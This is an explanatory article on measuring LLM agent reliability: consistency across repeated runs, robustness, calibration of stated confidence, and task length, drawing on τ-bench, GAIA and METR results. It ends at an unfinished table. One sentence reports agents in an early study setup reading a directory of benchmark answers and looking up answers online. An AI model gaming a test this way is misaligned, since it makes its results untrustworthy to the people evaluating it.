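# Reliability metrics for LLM agents: consistency, calibration, cross-model agreement and performance on long tasks

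## What is reliability in an LLM agent, and why does a success rate not show it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues, so on its own it produces only text. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools to carry out a task. It queries a database, runs code or sends a message, then reads the result and acts again.

Suppose a customer asks an airline for a refund. The model cannot open the booking by itself, so a program around it, called the scaffold, gives it a list of tools, executes the tool calls it writes, keeps the conversation and refund policy in memory, and calls the model again with each new result. A step is one action and its result, such as looking up the booking and receiving the fare class. The refund might take a handful of steps: find the booking, check the policy, ask the customer to confirm, and issue the credit. A run is the whole attempt,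 and its trajectory is the record of its actions and results.

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of grading. One benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customers who want refunds, changed bookings and cancellations. Researchers usually report a success rate, the share of runs that succeed, often based on a single run of each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this average hides much of what a user needs to know before trusting an agent with real work.

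### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. Agent A solves the same six every time and never solves the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each run, independent of its other runs. Both have a success rate of 60%.

A single pass through the benchmark may not distinguish A from B, because about a quarter of the time B will solve exactly six tasks, as A does. A second pass will almost always distinguish them. A will solve the same six tasks again, while the chance that B repeats its six successes and four failures is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 1 in 840.

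| For a task picked at random from the ten | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 60% | 60% |
| All of five runs succeed | 60% | 8% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 60% | 99% |
| A retry succeeds after a failed run | 0% | 60% |

With A, an airline can find out which six kinds of request the agent handles, route those to it without checking its work, and leave the other four to staff. Each failure also recurs whenever the developers rerun the task, so they can study it and perhaps repair it. With B, sorting requests by kind doesn't help. The airline must either have someone check every case or accept that four in ten will go wrong without knowing which. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar agent, which approves the same refund in three attempts out of five and denies it in the other two. If those attempts were requests from five customers in identical circumstances,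 two would have a grievance and possibly a legal claim.

B can still be the better agent when results are easy to check and mistakes do no damage. If code has to pass a set of tests, for example, a user can run B until it does, and five attempts will nearly always be enough. More attempts would not fix A's four failures. Mistakes with refunds are harder to undo, since the money may have left the account before anyone looks. A's advantage also depends on recognising which kind of request has come in, and customers do not label their requests. Researchers call the measures in the table's second and third rows pass^k and pass@k, here with k = 5.

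Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the evaluation organisation updates as it tests new models, reports results for an agent running on GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's standard procedure is six runs per task, and an agent with a 90% chance of success would succeed in all six about half the time, so "always succeeded" doesn't mean that the agent is certain to succeed. When an agent always fails, the fault may lie in the task. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, after other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

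### What engineers mean by reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. A success rate resembles this probability but leaves out the period and the conditions. If five customers in a row bring the same request, agent A has a 60% chance of serving all five and agent B has an 8% chance, so their reliability differs when it is measured over more than one run.

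Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the definition can carry over to agents as it stands, and they give three reasons:

- Failure is ambiguous. An agent may pay out the right sum and yet skip the identity check on the way.
- Nobody can list in advance the requests, web pages and tools that an agent will meet, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to compute a failure rate.
- The operating conditions drift as the surrounding software, the data and the users' habits change.

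They therefore offer what they call a working operationalization, a set of behaviours that researchers can measure now, while the formal theory is still being developed. They looked at practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacture and other safety-critical industries, and found the same four concerns recurring under different names.

Consistency means that the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions, which aviation regulators require of flight-critical software. Robustness means that performance declines gradually when conditions worsen, such as when a tool times out or a customer words the request differently. Predictability means that the system can detect when it is likely to fail, so that a person can step in. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that the harm stays bounded when the system fails, so that it might misfile a document but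 would not delete a shared drive.

A and B differ only in consistency, but the four concerns interact. If B could flag its own failed runs, staff would redo only those cases, and B would be about as useful as A despite being very inconsistent. Predictability can therefore make up for inconsistency, at least when a failed run does no harm before it is flagged.

Reliability metrics would be redundant for an agent that never failed, since it would be consistent by definition and could state full confidence every time and be right. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that benchmark designers keep writing harder tasks as agents master the old ones. In a plain-language account of the work in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability concerns their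 nature. They also admit that the choice of reliability dimensions is partly subjective. More consistency is not always better. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

### Why the same request can produce different runs

It may seem odd that a computer program should behave like agent B at all. The most direct cause is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

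p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token's probability is 87% at T = 0.5, 64% at T = 1 and 45% at T = 2.

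An unlucky sample in a chat often changes only the wording. It can matter much more in an agent, because the scaffold executes the text as a command. In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, a few tokens separate a call that looks up the order from one that escalates the case to a human. Each run then continues from different results, and the two may never converge.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but does not make the output fully repeatable. In practice, the software then always takes the token with the highest score, but rounding can change the scores. Computers round numbers after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one scores higher. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have"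 43.91%, while another run of the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers diverged from that word on.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in the order of the additions to server load, as Willison (2025) reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The lab disputed the common explanation that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable sequence. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with traffic. Batch size affects how the hardware groups its sums, so a customer's result can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Only whoever runs the server can fix this, by using routines that do not depend on batch size. The lab wrote such routines and used them to run a small open model, Qwen3-8B, deterministically.

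Yuan and colleagues measured the size of these effects by running four small open models at temperature zero on twelve hardware set-ups, which differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy was the same on all twelve. The 9-point figure is the extreme case. The same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point on MATH500, a much larger set of problems, and the models that did not write out long reasoning varied less on AIME. All four models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered questions without tools, so the results are little guide to the size of the effect in a large commercial agent. They do show that a temperature of zero does not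 guarantee repeatable results. Many current models also do not let users adjust the temperature, which is why Rabanser and colleagues had to leave reasoning models at the providers' defaults.

Other sources of variation lie outside the model. Those listed by Hydari and Iqbal include memory and search results that change what the model reads, time-outs that trigger a retry, live databases, and providers that update a model without notice. If the last seat on a flight sells between two runs, the agent faces different conditions in the second run. The final answer alone does not show which of these sources affected a run, so Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the whole trajectory.

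Perfect repeatability would not make B reliable. Removing every source of variation between runs would make B handle an identical message the same way each time, whether rightly or wrongly. Another customer would word the request differently, and if the model is nearly tied between options at an important step, the new wording may be enough to change the outcome.

### Three meanings of a long task

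Variation within a run can do more damage when the task is long, but "long" can refer to the time a skilled human would need, the number of steps the agent takes, or the time that elapses while the agent works. A clerk might need ten minutes for the refund. The agent might take six steps over forty seconds, or over two days if the customer is slow to reply.

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of agents on long tasks, is the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the method's main authors explains that the figure is the amount of human labour the agent can replace at that success rate, though people regularly misread it as the length of time the agent can work alone. The author adds that agents that solve a task are usually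 much faster than people. According to METR's page, they are several times faster, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, an agent often writes a program in one go where a human would try, look something up and try again.

Measuring a task's length by the time a human needs has the advantage of not depending on the agent, though the time varies with the person. METR's contractors are skilled but come to each task with little background, so someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner. The task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one.

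Step counts are harder to compare across agents. If a scaffold lets the model write one script that performs twenty lookups, it may record one step where another scaffold records twenty. Clock time is an even worse measure of difficulty, because it varies so much with the provider and set-up that METR does not report exact figures for it. A claim that an agent "worked for thirty hours" therefore does not show whether the same job would have taken a person an afternoon or a month.

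An airline testing an agent with a 60% success rate would still want to know whether the agent would treat the same request the same way tomorrow, whether it is usually right when it reports that it is sure, and whether a second model checking its work would miss the same errors. If the success rate comes from ten-minute refunds, the airline would also want to know what the rate would be on a job that would take a person all day.

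## How consistent is an agent when it repeats the same task?

An airline can test how consistently its agent handles a refund request by running the same request several times and counting the successes. Researchers summarise such counts with pass@k ("pass at k"), the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. They compute each measure for each task and then average over the benchmark.

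Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where tests can identify a working program among several attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where the agent gets only one attempt per customer.

### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of one task and the airline wants to know pass^4. The obvious method is to raise the success rate, 0.75, to the fourth power, which gives 0.32. Yao and colleagues use a different estimate:

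pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Here n is the number of runs, c is the number of successes, and C(c,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of c. Eight runs contain C(8,4) = 70 groups of four. C(6,4) = 15 of those groups consist entirely of successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21.

The answers differ because 0.75 is itself an estimate. The success rate observed in eight runs can be above or below the agent's true rate, and an overestimate raises the fourth power more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. If the true rate is 0.75, the true pass^4 is 0.32, but raising the observed rate to the fourth power gives 0.39 on average. Counting groups gives an average of 0.32, which matches the true value, so that estimate is unbiased. This holds if the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

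An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. One more success in the eight runs would have raised the estimate from 0.21 to 0.50, so researchers need to average the estimates from many tasks to get a meaningful figure. Estimating pass^k also requires at least k runs of each task, so measuring pass^8 takes a lot of compute.

The same counting gives pass@k as 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). Only two of the eight runs failed, so every group of four includes a success and the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

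Pass^k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks. Agent A's pass^5 of 0.60 is the average of 1 on the six tasks it always solves and 0 on the other four, while agent B's is 0.08 on every task. For any agent with an average success rate p, pass^k lies between p^k, when the agent is equally likely to solve every task, and p, when it either always or never solves each task. The closer pass^k is to p, the more the failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

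### GPT-4o on τ-bench

Yao and colleagues' τ-bench simulates two businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. A language model plays a customer, following a script the agent can't see, and the agent must serve that customer by querying and changing a database under a written policy. A program checks that the final database matches the one correct result and that the agent gave the customer any facts the task requires, such as the amount of a refund. The agent can take any steps and use any wording to get there.

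The best agent tested used GPT-4o and succeeded in 61% of single runs on the shop's tasks and 35% on the airline's. Its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was just under 25%. That figure would have been 2% if the agent had a 61% chance of solving each task on every run, and 61% if it always solved some tasks and never solved the others. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, though less completely than agent A's.

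The researchers read 36 failed runs and found features of the tasks that would cause trouble on any attempt. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the policy allows only one exchange per order. The agent exchanged the first item separately and then could not exchange the second. Wrong decisions of this kind made up a quarter of the failures. A little over half involved a wrong detail, such as picking the wrong lamp from a long inventory, and in the rest the agent completed only part of the request. The agent also failed more often on tasks that required more database changes.

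Some of the inconsistency may have come from the simulated customer. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so the customer phrased the same request differently from run to run. This is realistic, but it means that pass^k on τ-bench measures the agent's response to varied wording as well as its own variability.

### Consistency of outcomes, actions and costs

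An agent that fails a task every time has a pass^k of zero on it, even though its behaviour is perfectly repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score for repeatability alone. Their outcome consistency score starts from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1−p) for a task with success rate p. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

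1 − 4p(1−p) = (2p−1)²

which they average over all tasks. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that approves a refund in three attempts out of five therefore scores almost zero on that request.

Multiplying out the square and averaging gives a score of 1 − 4(pass^1 − pass^2), where pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. Outcome consistency therefore rescales the drop in success rate when two runs both have to succeed. It depends only on whether each run succeeds, so an agent that gave five different wrong answers to a question would count as perfectly consistent.

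Like the obvious method for pass^4, the formula overstates consistency when there are few runs, because it squares an observed success rate. With K runs per task, the error averages 4p(1−p)/K. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2.

The other consistency measures cover how the agent worked. To compare which actions it takes, Rabanser and colleagues calculate each action's share of a run, such as 50% database lookups, 25% messages and 25% refunds. They then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each pair of runs, a standard measure of how far two sets of shares differ, based on how far each lies from their average. It is 0 for identical shares and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for runs with no actions in common. To compare the order of actions, they count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one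 run's sequence into the other's, and divide by the length of the longer sequence. In both cases they average over all pairs of runs and subtract the result from 1, so a higher score means more similar runs.

Suppose one run looks up the booking, reads the policy, asks for confirmation and issues the refund, while another does the same but reads the policy first. Both runs take the same actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the four steps, so the order score is 0.5.

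Resource consistency measures how similar an agent's resource use is across runs. Princeton's page of definitions lists cost, time, calls to outside software, number of actions, errors and delay per call. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and convert the average, x, into a score of exp(−x). An average ratio of 30% gives a score of 0.74. On the page, the measure covers every run, but in an appendix to the paper, Rabanser and colleagues restrict it to successful runs, which would leave out the resources used in long failed attempts.

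### What the Princeton study found

The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA. Most people can answer GAIA's questions, but they require several steps of browsing the web, reading files or running code. The plan was to run each task five times, with one scaffold per benchmark and the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it.

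The final version also fixed some leaks. In the original set-up, the agents could read a directory that contained GAIA's answers, and many of them had gone straight to copies of the answers online. This matters for consistency because an agent that looks up the answer has little reason to vary. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for the final version, shows these scores, averaged over the two benchmarks:

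| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Similarity of order | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. The median was 0.70. A task with mixed results can score no more than 0.36, so the median agent must have had mixed results on between 31% and 47% of its tasks. The most consistent agent had mixed results on at least 14%. If each task was run five times, correcting for small-sample bias would lower the median to about 0.63 and the range to between 0.44 and 0.84.

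Applying the same correction for five runs to the dashboard's numbers gives an approximate pass^2 for current models, which is the chance that two runs in a row both succeed. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71% of single runs, averaged over the two benchmarks, and its outcome consistency of 0.71 implies a pass^2 of about 62%. The most consistent agent drops from 79% for one run to about 75% for two, while the least consistent drops from 50% to about 36%.

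The best evidence on pass^5 is indirect and comes from an error in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. The formula divided one kind of variance by another, so every task with mixed results scored zero, even if four of the five runs agreed. Readers spotted the error, and the final version uses the formula above. The range of 30% to 75% in the blog post by Rabanser and colleagues was calculated with the faulty formula, so it is not comparable with the table. The old scores are still useful, because they equal the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

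Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page from before the correction, shows one agent that succeeded in 108 of its 130 runs (83%) and had the same outcome all five times on 20 of the 26 tasks. The six tasks with mixed results can account for at most four successes each, or 24 in total, so the agent must have solved at least 17 tasks every time. Its pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five runs, is therefore between 65% and 77%. Another agent succeeded in 78% of runs but had the same outcome all five times on only 13 tasks, which puts its pass^5 between 38% and 50% by the same reasoning. The two agents' success rates differ by less than 5 points and their pass^5 scores by at least 15, but 26 tasks are too few to show that the difference would hold up on another set.

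All 15 agents scored higher for consistency in which actions they took than in the order they took them, by 0.09 to 0.19. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a sign of unstable planning. However, two runs that use different actions must also differ as sequences, and under these definitions the order score can never exceed the action score. The gap may also be harmless, since it usually doesn't matter whether an agent reads the refund policy before or after it opens the booking. A varying order does make the agent's work harder to audit, and the researchers suggest that users who value flexibility leave these two measures out of the overall score.

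Agents were less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench, where the list of possible actions is short. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, apparently GAIA, and 0.84 on the other. For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three levels of difficulty. It was not lowest at the middle level, as one might expect if agents nearly always solved the easy questions and nearly always failed the hard ones. Costs became less predictable on the harder questions, where the Gemini and Claude models in particular took many more actions.

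Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. An extreme case is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives it an outcome consistency of 0.76 on τ-bench, with a success rate of 20.5%. The figures fit three runs per task rather than five. If there were three, the model failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks every time and solved at most three every time, so its consistency came mostly from repeated failure. This example doesn't settle how far the score is independent of accuracy in general.

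Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Some of the extra variation could also come from random sampling, because the models that the study classes as small and efficient all ran at temperature zero, while the reasoning models, which include several of the largest, ran at their providers' default settings. The study can't separate these two explanations. The researchers also point out that temperature zero may make the models that used it look more consistent than they would be in practice, because users who want the best accuracy may need a higher setting.

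### When the wording or the tools change

Customers rarely repeat a request in the same words, and the airline's software changes too, so Rabanser and colleagues reran the tasks under three kinds of altered conditions. Their robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

To test changes of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands might become "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". The filters they describe removed stray formatting and very short paraphrases. These filters would not catch a paraphrase that lost a detail, and an agent that failed because of the missing detail would look less robust than it is.

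To change the tools, they altered formats but kept the content. For example, a field called flight_number became flightNumber, and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. To simulate faults, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, mostly through time-outs, server errors and rate-limit errors.

Agents were least robust to rewording, with a median score on the dashboard of 0.87 for reworded prompts, 0.96 for altered formats and 1.00 for faults. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but stumble over phrasing, and they describe prompt robustness as the key differentiator between models. Across all 15 agents, however, scores vary about as much for faults (0.81 to 1.00) as for wording (0.76 to 0.96). Prompt robustness is the better differentiator only among the eight agents with perfect fault scores, whose wording scores range from 0.83 to 0.96.

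The fault test may also have been too easy. In the researchers' pseudocode, the program that injects a fault then automatically retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the code ran as written, the agent would have seen an error on about 2% of its tool calls, and four out of five runs with ten calls would have contained no visible fault. A perfect score would then mainly show that the agent had few errors to recover from. The researchers caution that their tests cover only some of the disruptions agents meet in use.

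Wording mattered more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the freedom GAIA allows. A misread request in τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, but on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

The ratio is a fairly crude measure. An agent that solved half the tasks only with the original wording and the other half only with the paraphrases would score a perfect 1. For weak models, the ratio also depends on very few successes. Claude 3 Haiku apparently succeeded in only 16 runs on τ-bench, so one fewer success would lower its score from 1.00 to 0.94, the score it received for altered formats.

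### Combining the conditions

In practice, these conditions occur together. A customer can phrase a request oddly on the same day that the booking system keeps timing out. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) proposed measuring them jointly with a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ). This is the average pass^k over a set of tasks when ε is the intensity of the rewording and λ is the intensity of the faults. R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary success rate, R(8, 0, 0) is pass^8 under normal conditions, and increasing ε or λ shows how much of the agent's reliability remains under stress. As in τ-bench, a program checks the final state of a database, so an agent can handle a reworded request by any route that leads to the right result.

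The experiments covered only a small part of this surface. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long since superseded, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task was run twice under each combination of three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. Both models were tested in two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures.

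Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording tested, or from 155 to 141 successes in 160 runs. That drop is large enough to take seriously, though the runs come from only 20 tasks. Other comparisons rest on much smaller differences. With the heaviest rewording, ReAct succeeded in 72 of 80 runs and Reflexion in 69, which is weak support for Gupta's conclusion that ReAct, the simpler design, holds up better under stress. The finding that rate limits were the most harmful kind of fault depends on a difference of two runs in 80.

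Here, faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 points for Reflexion, about as much as the rewording did and much more than in the Princeton study. Gupta's program passed the error or the damaged data straight to the agent to deal with. The ReAct agents recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they met, and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. Whether an agent appears more sensitive to wording or to faults therefore depends partly on how many faults reach it.

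## Does an agent's stated confidence match its results?

An inconsistent agent like B can still be useful if it flags its own failed runs. To find out whether an agent can do this, the airline needs a confidence figure for each run and a way to test whether those figures can be trusted.

### Ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest method is to ask the agent to state its confidence as a number. The airline can ask before the task to decide whether to give the agent the job, or afterwards to decide whether a person should check the work.

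Other methods infer confidence from how the model produces its output. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that need only the model's text from methods that need access to its internals.

Token probabilities need that access. A low probability for a token such as "approved" means the model could easily have written something else. These probabilities are more informative for a one-word answer than for an agent. An agent that opened the wrong booking at step two may still write "your refund has been issued" with near certainty at step six. A low probability may also mean only that the model could have worded the same answer in several ways, so some researchers group answers by meaning before measuring how much the answers vary.

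Confidence can be estimated from how often repeated samples agree, which requires only the agent's text output. An airline could have its agent handle the same request five times in a test copy of its booking system and count how many runs end the same way. If four do, the confidence is 80%. This costs five times as much as a single run, and an agent that makes the same mistake in all five would get a confidence of 100%.

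Users of a closed model, which they can reach only through the provider's interface, can always ask the agent how confident it is or rerun the task, but they can see token probabilities only if the provider makes them available. Rabanser and colleagues write that the interfaces to models such as GPT-4 and Claude do not expose these probabilities, although OpenAI has offered them for the most likely tokens in some models, including GPT-4o. They add that training a separate model to predict failures requires labelled runs, and that having a second model judge each run adds cost and delay. They therefore asked the agents for their confidence, as most users would.

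### Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score

If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the runs to which it gives 80% confidence succeed. To test this, researchers sort runs into bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. They find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of runs that succeeded, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more runs:

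calibration error = Σ (n(b)/N) × |s(b) − c(b)|

Here N is the total number of runs, and bin b contains n(b) runs with success rate s(b) and average confidence c(b). ECE stands for expected calibration error.

The measured calibration error depends on the width of the bins. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 80% to 90%. Half its runs have a confidence of 81% and all succeed, while the other half have a confidence of 89% and succeed only 70% of the time. Average confidence and average success are both 85%, so the bin shows no error, even though the more confident runs did worse. Narrower bins would separate these two groups, but each bin would hold fewer runs, so its success rate would be noisier. Because of noise, even an agent that always states 70% confidence and has exactly a 70% chance of success will show a calibration error of about 0.04 on average in 100 runs.

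AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed run, with a tie counting as half. The curve plots the share of successes above each possible confidence cut-off against the share of failures above it. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

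The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Two agents that both succeed 70% of the time show how the three scores can disagree:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% on every run | 95% on successes, 60% on failures |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.215 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
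| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Agent D states 95% confidence on 70% of its runs and succeeds on all of them, a gap of 5 points. It states 60% confidence on the other 30% and fails on all of them, a gap of 60 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the runs gives a calibration error of (0.7 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.60) = 0.215.

D is still much more useful for deciding what to check. Out of 100 refunds, staff could check the 30 that D rated at 60% and catch every mistake. If they checked 30 of C's at random, they would catch nine on average. Once the airline has seen enough results, it can also correct D's figures by treating 95% as 100% and 60% as zero. Correcting C's figures this way wouldn't help, because they are the same for every run. C is better only for estimating the total number of mistakes, which might matter for a budget.

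Some real agents behave like C. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working on simulated household tasks. With random sampling switched off, it stated exactly 50% confidence at the start of every task in a test, although its overall success rate was about 20%.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of success. If the true chance is p and the agent reports c, the expected score is

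p(1−c)² + (1−p)c² = p(1−p) + (c−p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second is smallest when c equals p. Because of the first term, the score also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Using the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, instead of its square, would reward exaggeration. If the true chance of success were 70%, an agent that reported 70% would have an average error of 0.42, and one that reported 100% would have 0.30. Calibration error does not reward exaggeration, but an agent can get a perfect score by reporting its average success rate every time, as C does.

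### Confidence in finished tasks

In the Princeton study of 15 models on τ-bench and GAIA, each agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100 after finishing. The prompt for this rating came after the full history of the run. It listed points to consider, such as whether any errors had occurred, and described 81 to 100 as "very confident". If the reply contained no readable number, the researchers' program estimated the confidence from the number of errors in the run.

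Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Figures for three models on Princeton's dashboard illustrate the change. The τ-bench scores come from its *taubench airline* pages for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 and its page for Claude 3 Haiku. The GAIA scores come from its *Benchmark* page and can be matched to the models using their averages over both benchmarks. The dashboard subtracts calibration error and the Brier score from 1, but the table gives the original values.

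| Model and release date | Benchmark | Success rate | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | τ-bench | 21% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | τ-bench | 60% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | τ-bench | 79% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GAIA | 13% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GAIA | 33% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
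| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 63% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

An agent that always gives high confidence can become better calibrated by succeeding more often, but this does not explain GPT-5.2's calibration error of 0.19 on GAIA, where its success rate was 33%. At that success rate, an agent that gave 95% confidence on every question would have an error of 0.62, so GPT-5.2's stated confidence must have been much lower.

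The explanation does fit the agent with the highest success rate on GAIA, 79%. Its calibration error is 0.21 and its Brier score is 0.20, almost exactly what it would get by stating 100% confidence on every question. Its AUROC of 0.57 is the lowest of the 15. The best calibrated agent on GAIA has a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on this benchmark. They found that the later Opus 4.7 was the only model they tested that was consistently underconfident on it.

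Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can judge their success more easily on τ-bench because there are few possible actions and the simulated customer's replies may reveal whether the request was met. GAIA's open-ended web searches give less feedback. The kinds of mistakes agents make may also explain why some of the strongest agents are poor at ranking their GAIA answers by confidence. A weak agent often fails in obvious ways, such as being unable to open a file. A stronger agent gets past these obstacles, so more of its remaining failures may be plausible wrong answers, which are harder to spot.

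The τ-bench results are less clear than they look in the table. In a figure caption, Rabanser and colleagues describe all the agents as severely overconfident on this benchmark. They also found that having an agent hand over its least confident runs raised accuracy modestly, and only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. GPT-5.5's calibration error of 0.11 and AUROC of 0.72 are hard to reconcile with the description of severe overconfidence. Only about a fifth of its runs failed, on a set of 26 tasks, so the AUROC depends on few failures and could easily change with a different set of tasks.

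Claude 3 Haiku's AUROC of 0.41 would normally mean that its confidence tended to be higher in failed runs than in successful ones. The low score could also come from ties, where a successful run and a failed run have the same stated confidence. The paper's formula gives no credit for a tie, so an agent that always gave 70% would score 0 rather than 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues call the formula equivalent to the standard AUROC, but that is true only if there are no ties, and agents that answer in round numbers will produce many ties.

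### Before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' confidence at different points in the same software tasks. It used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent must fix a bug or add a feature in an existing program, usually by changing several files. The agents used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors.

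A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the task, it could read the issue and the code but could not run or change anything. During the task, it saw the run so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of code changes). In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The experiment measures how well a model judges the work of a copy of itself, which is slightly different from an agent rating its own run.

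| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
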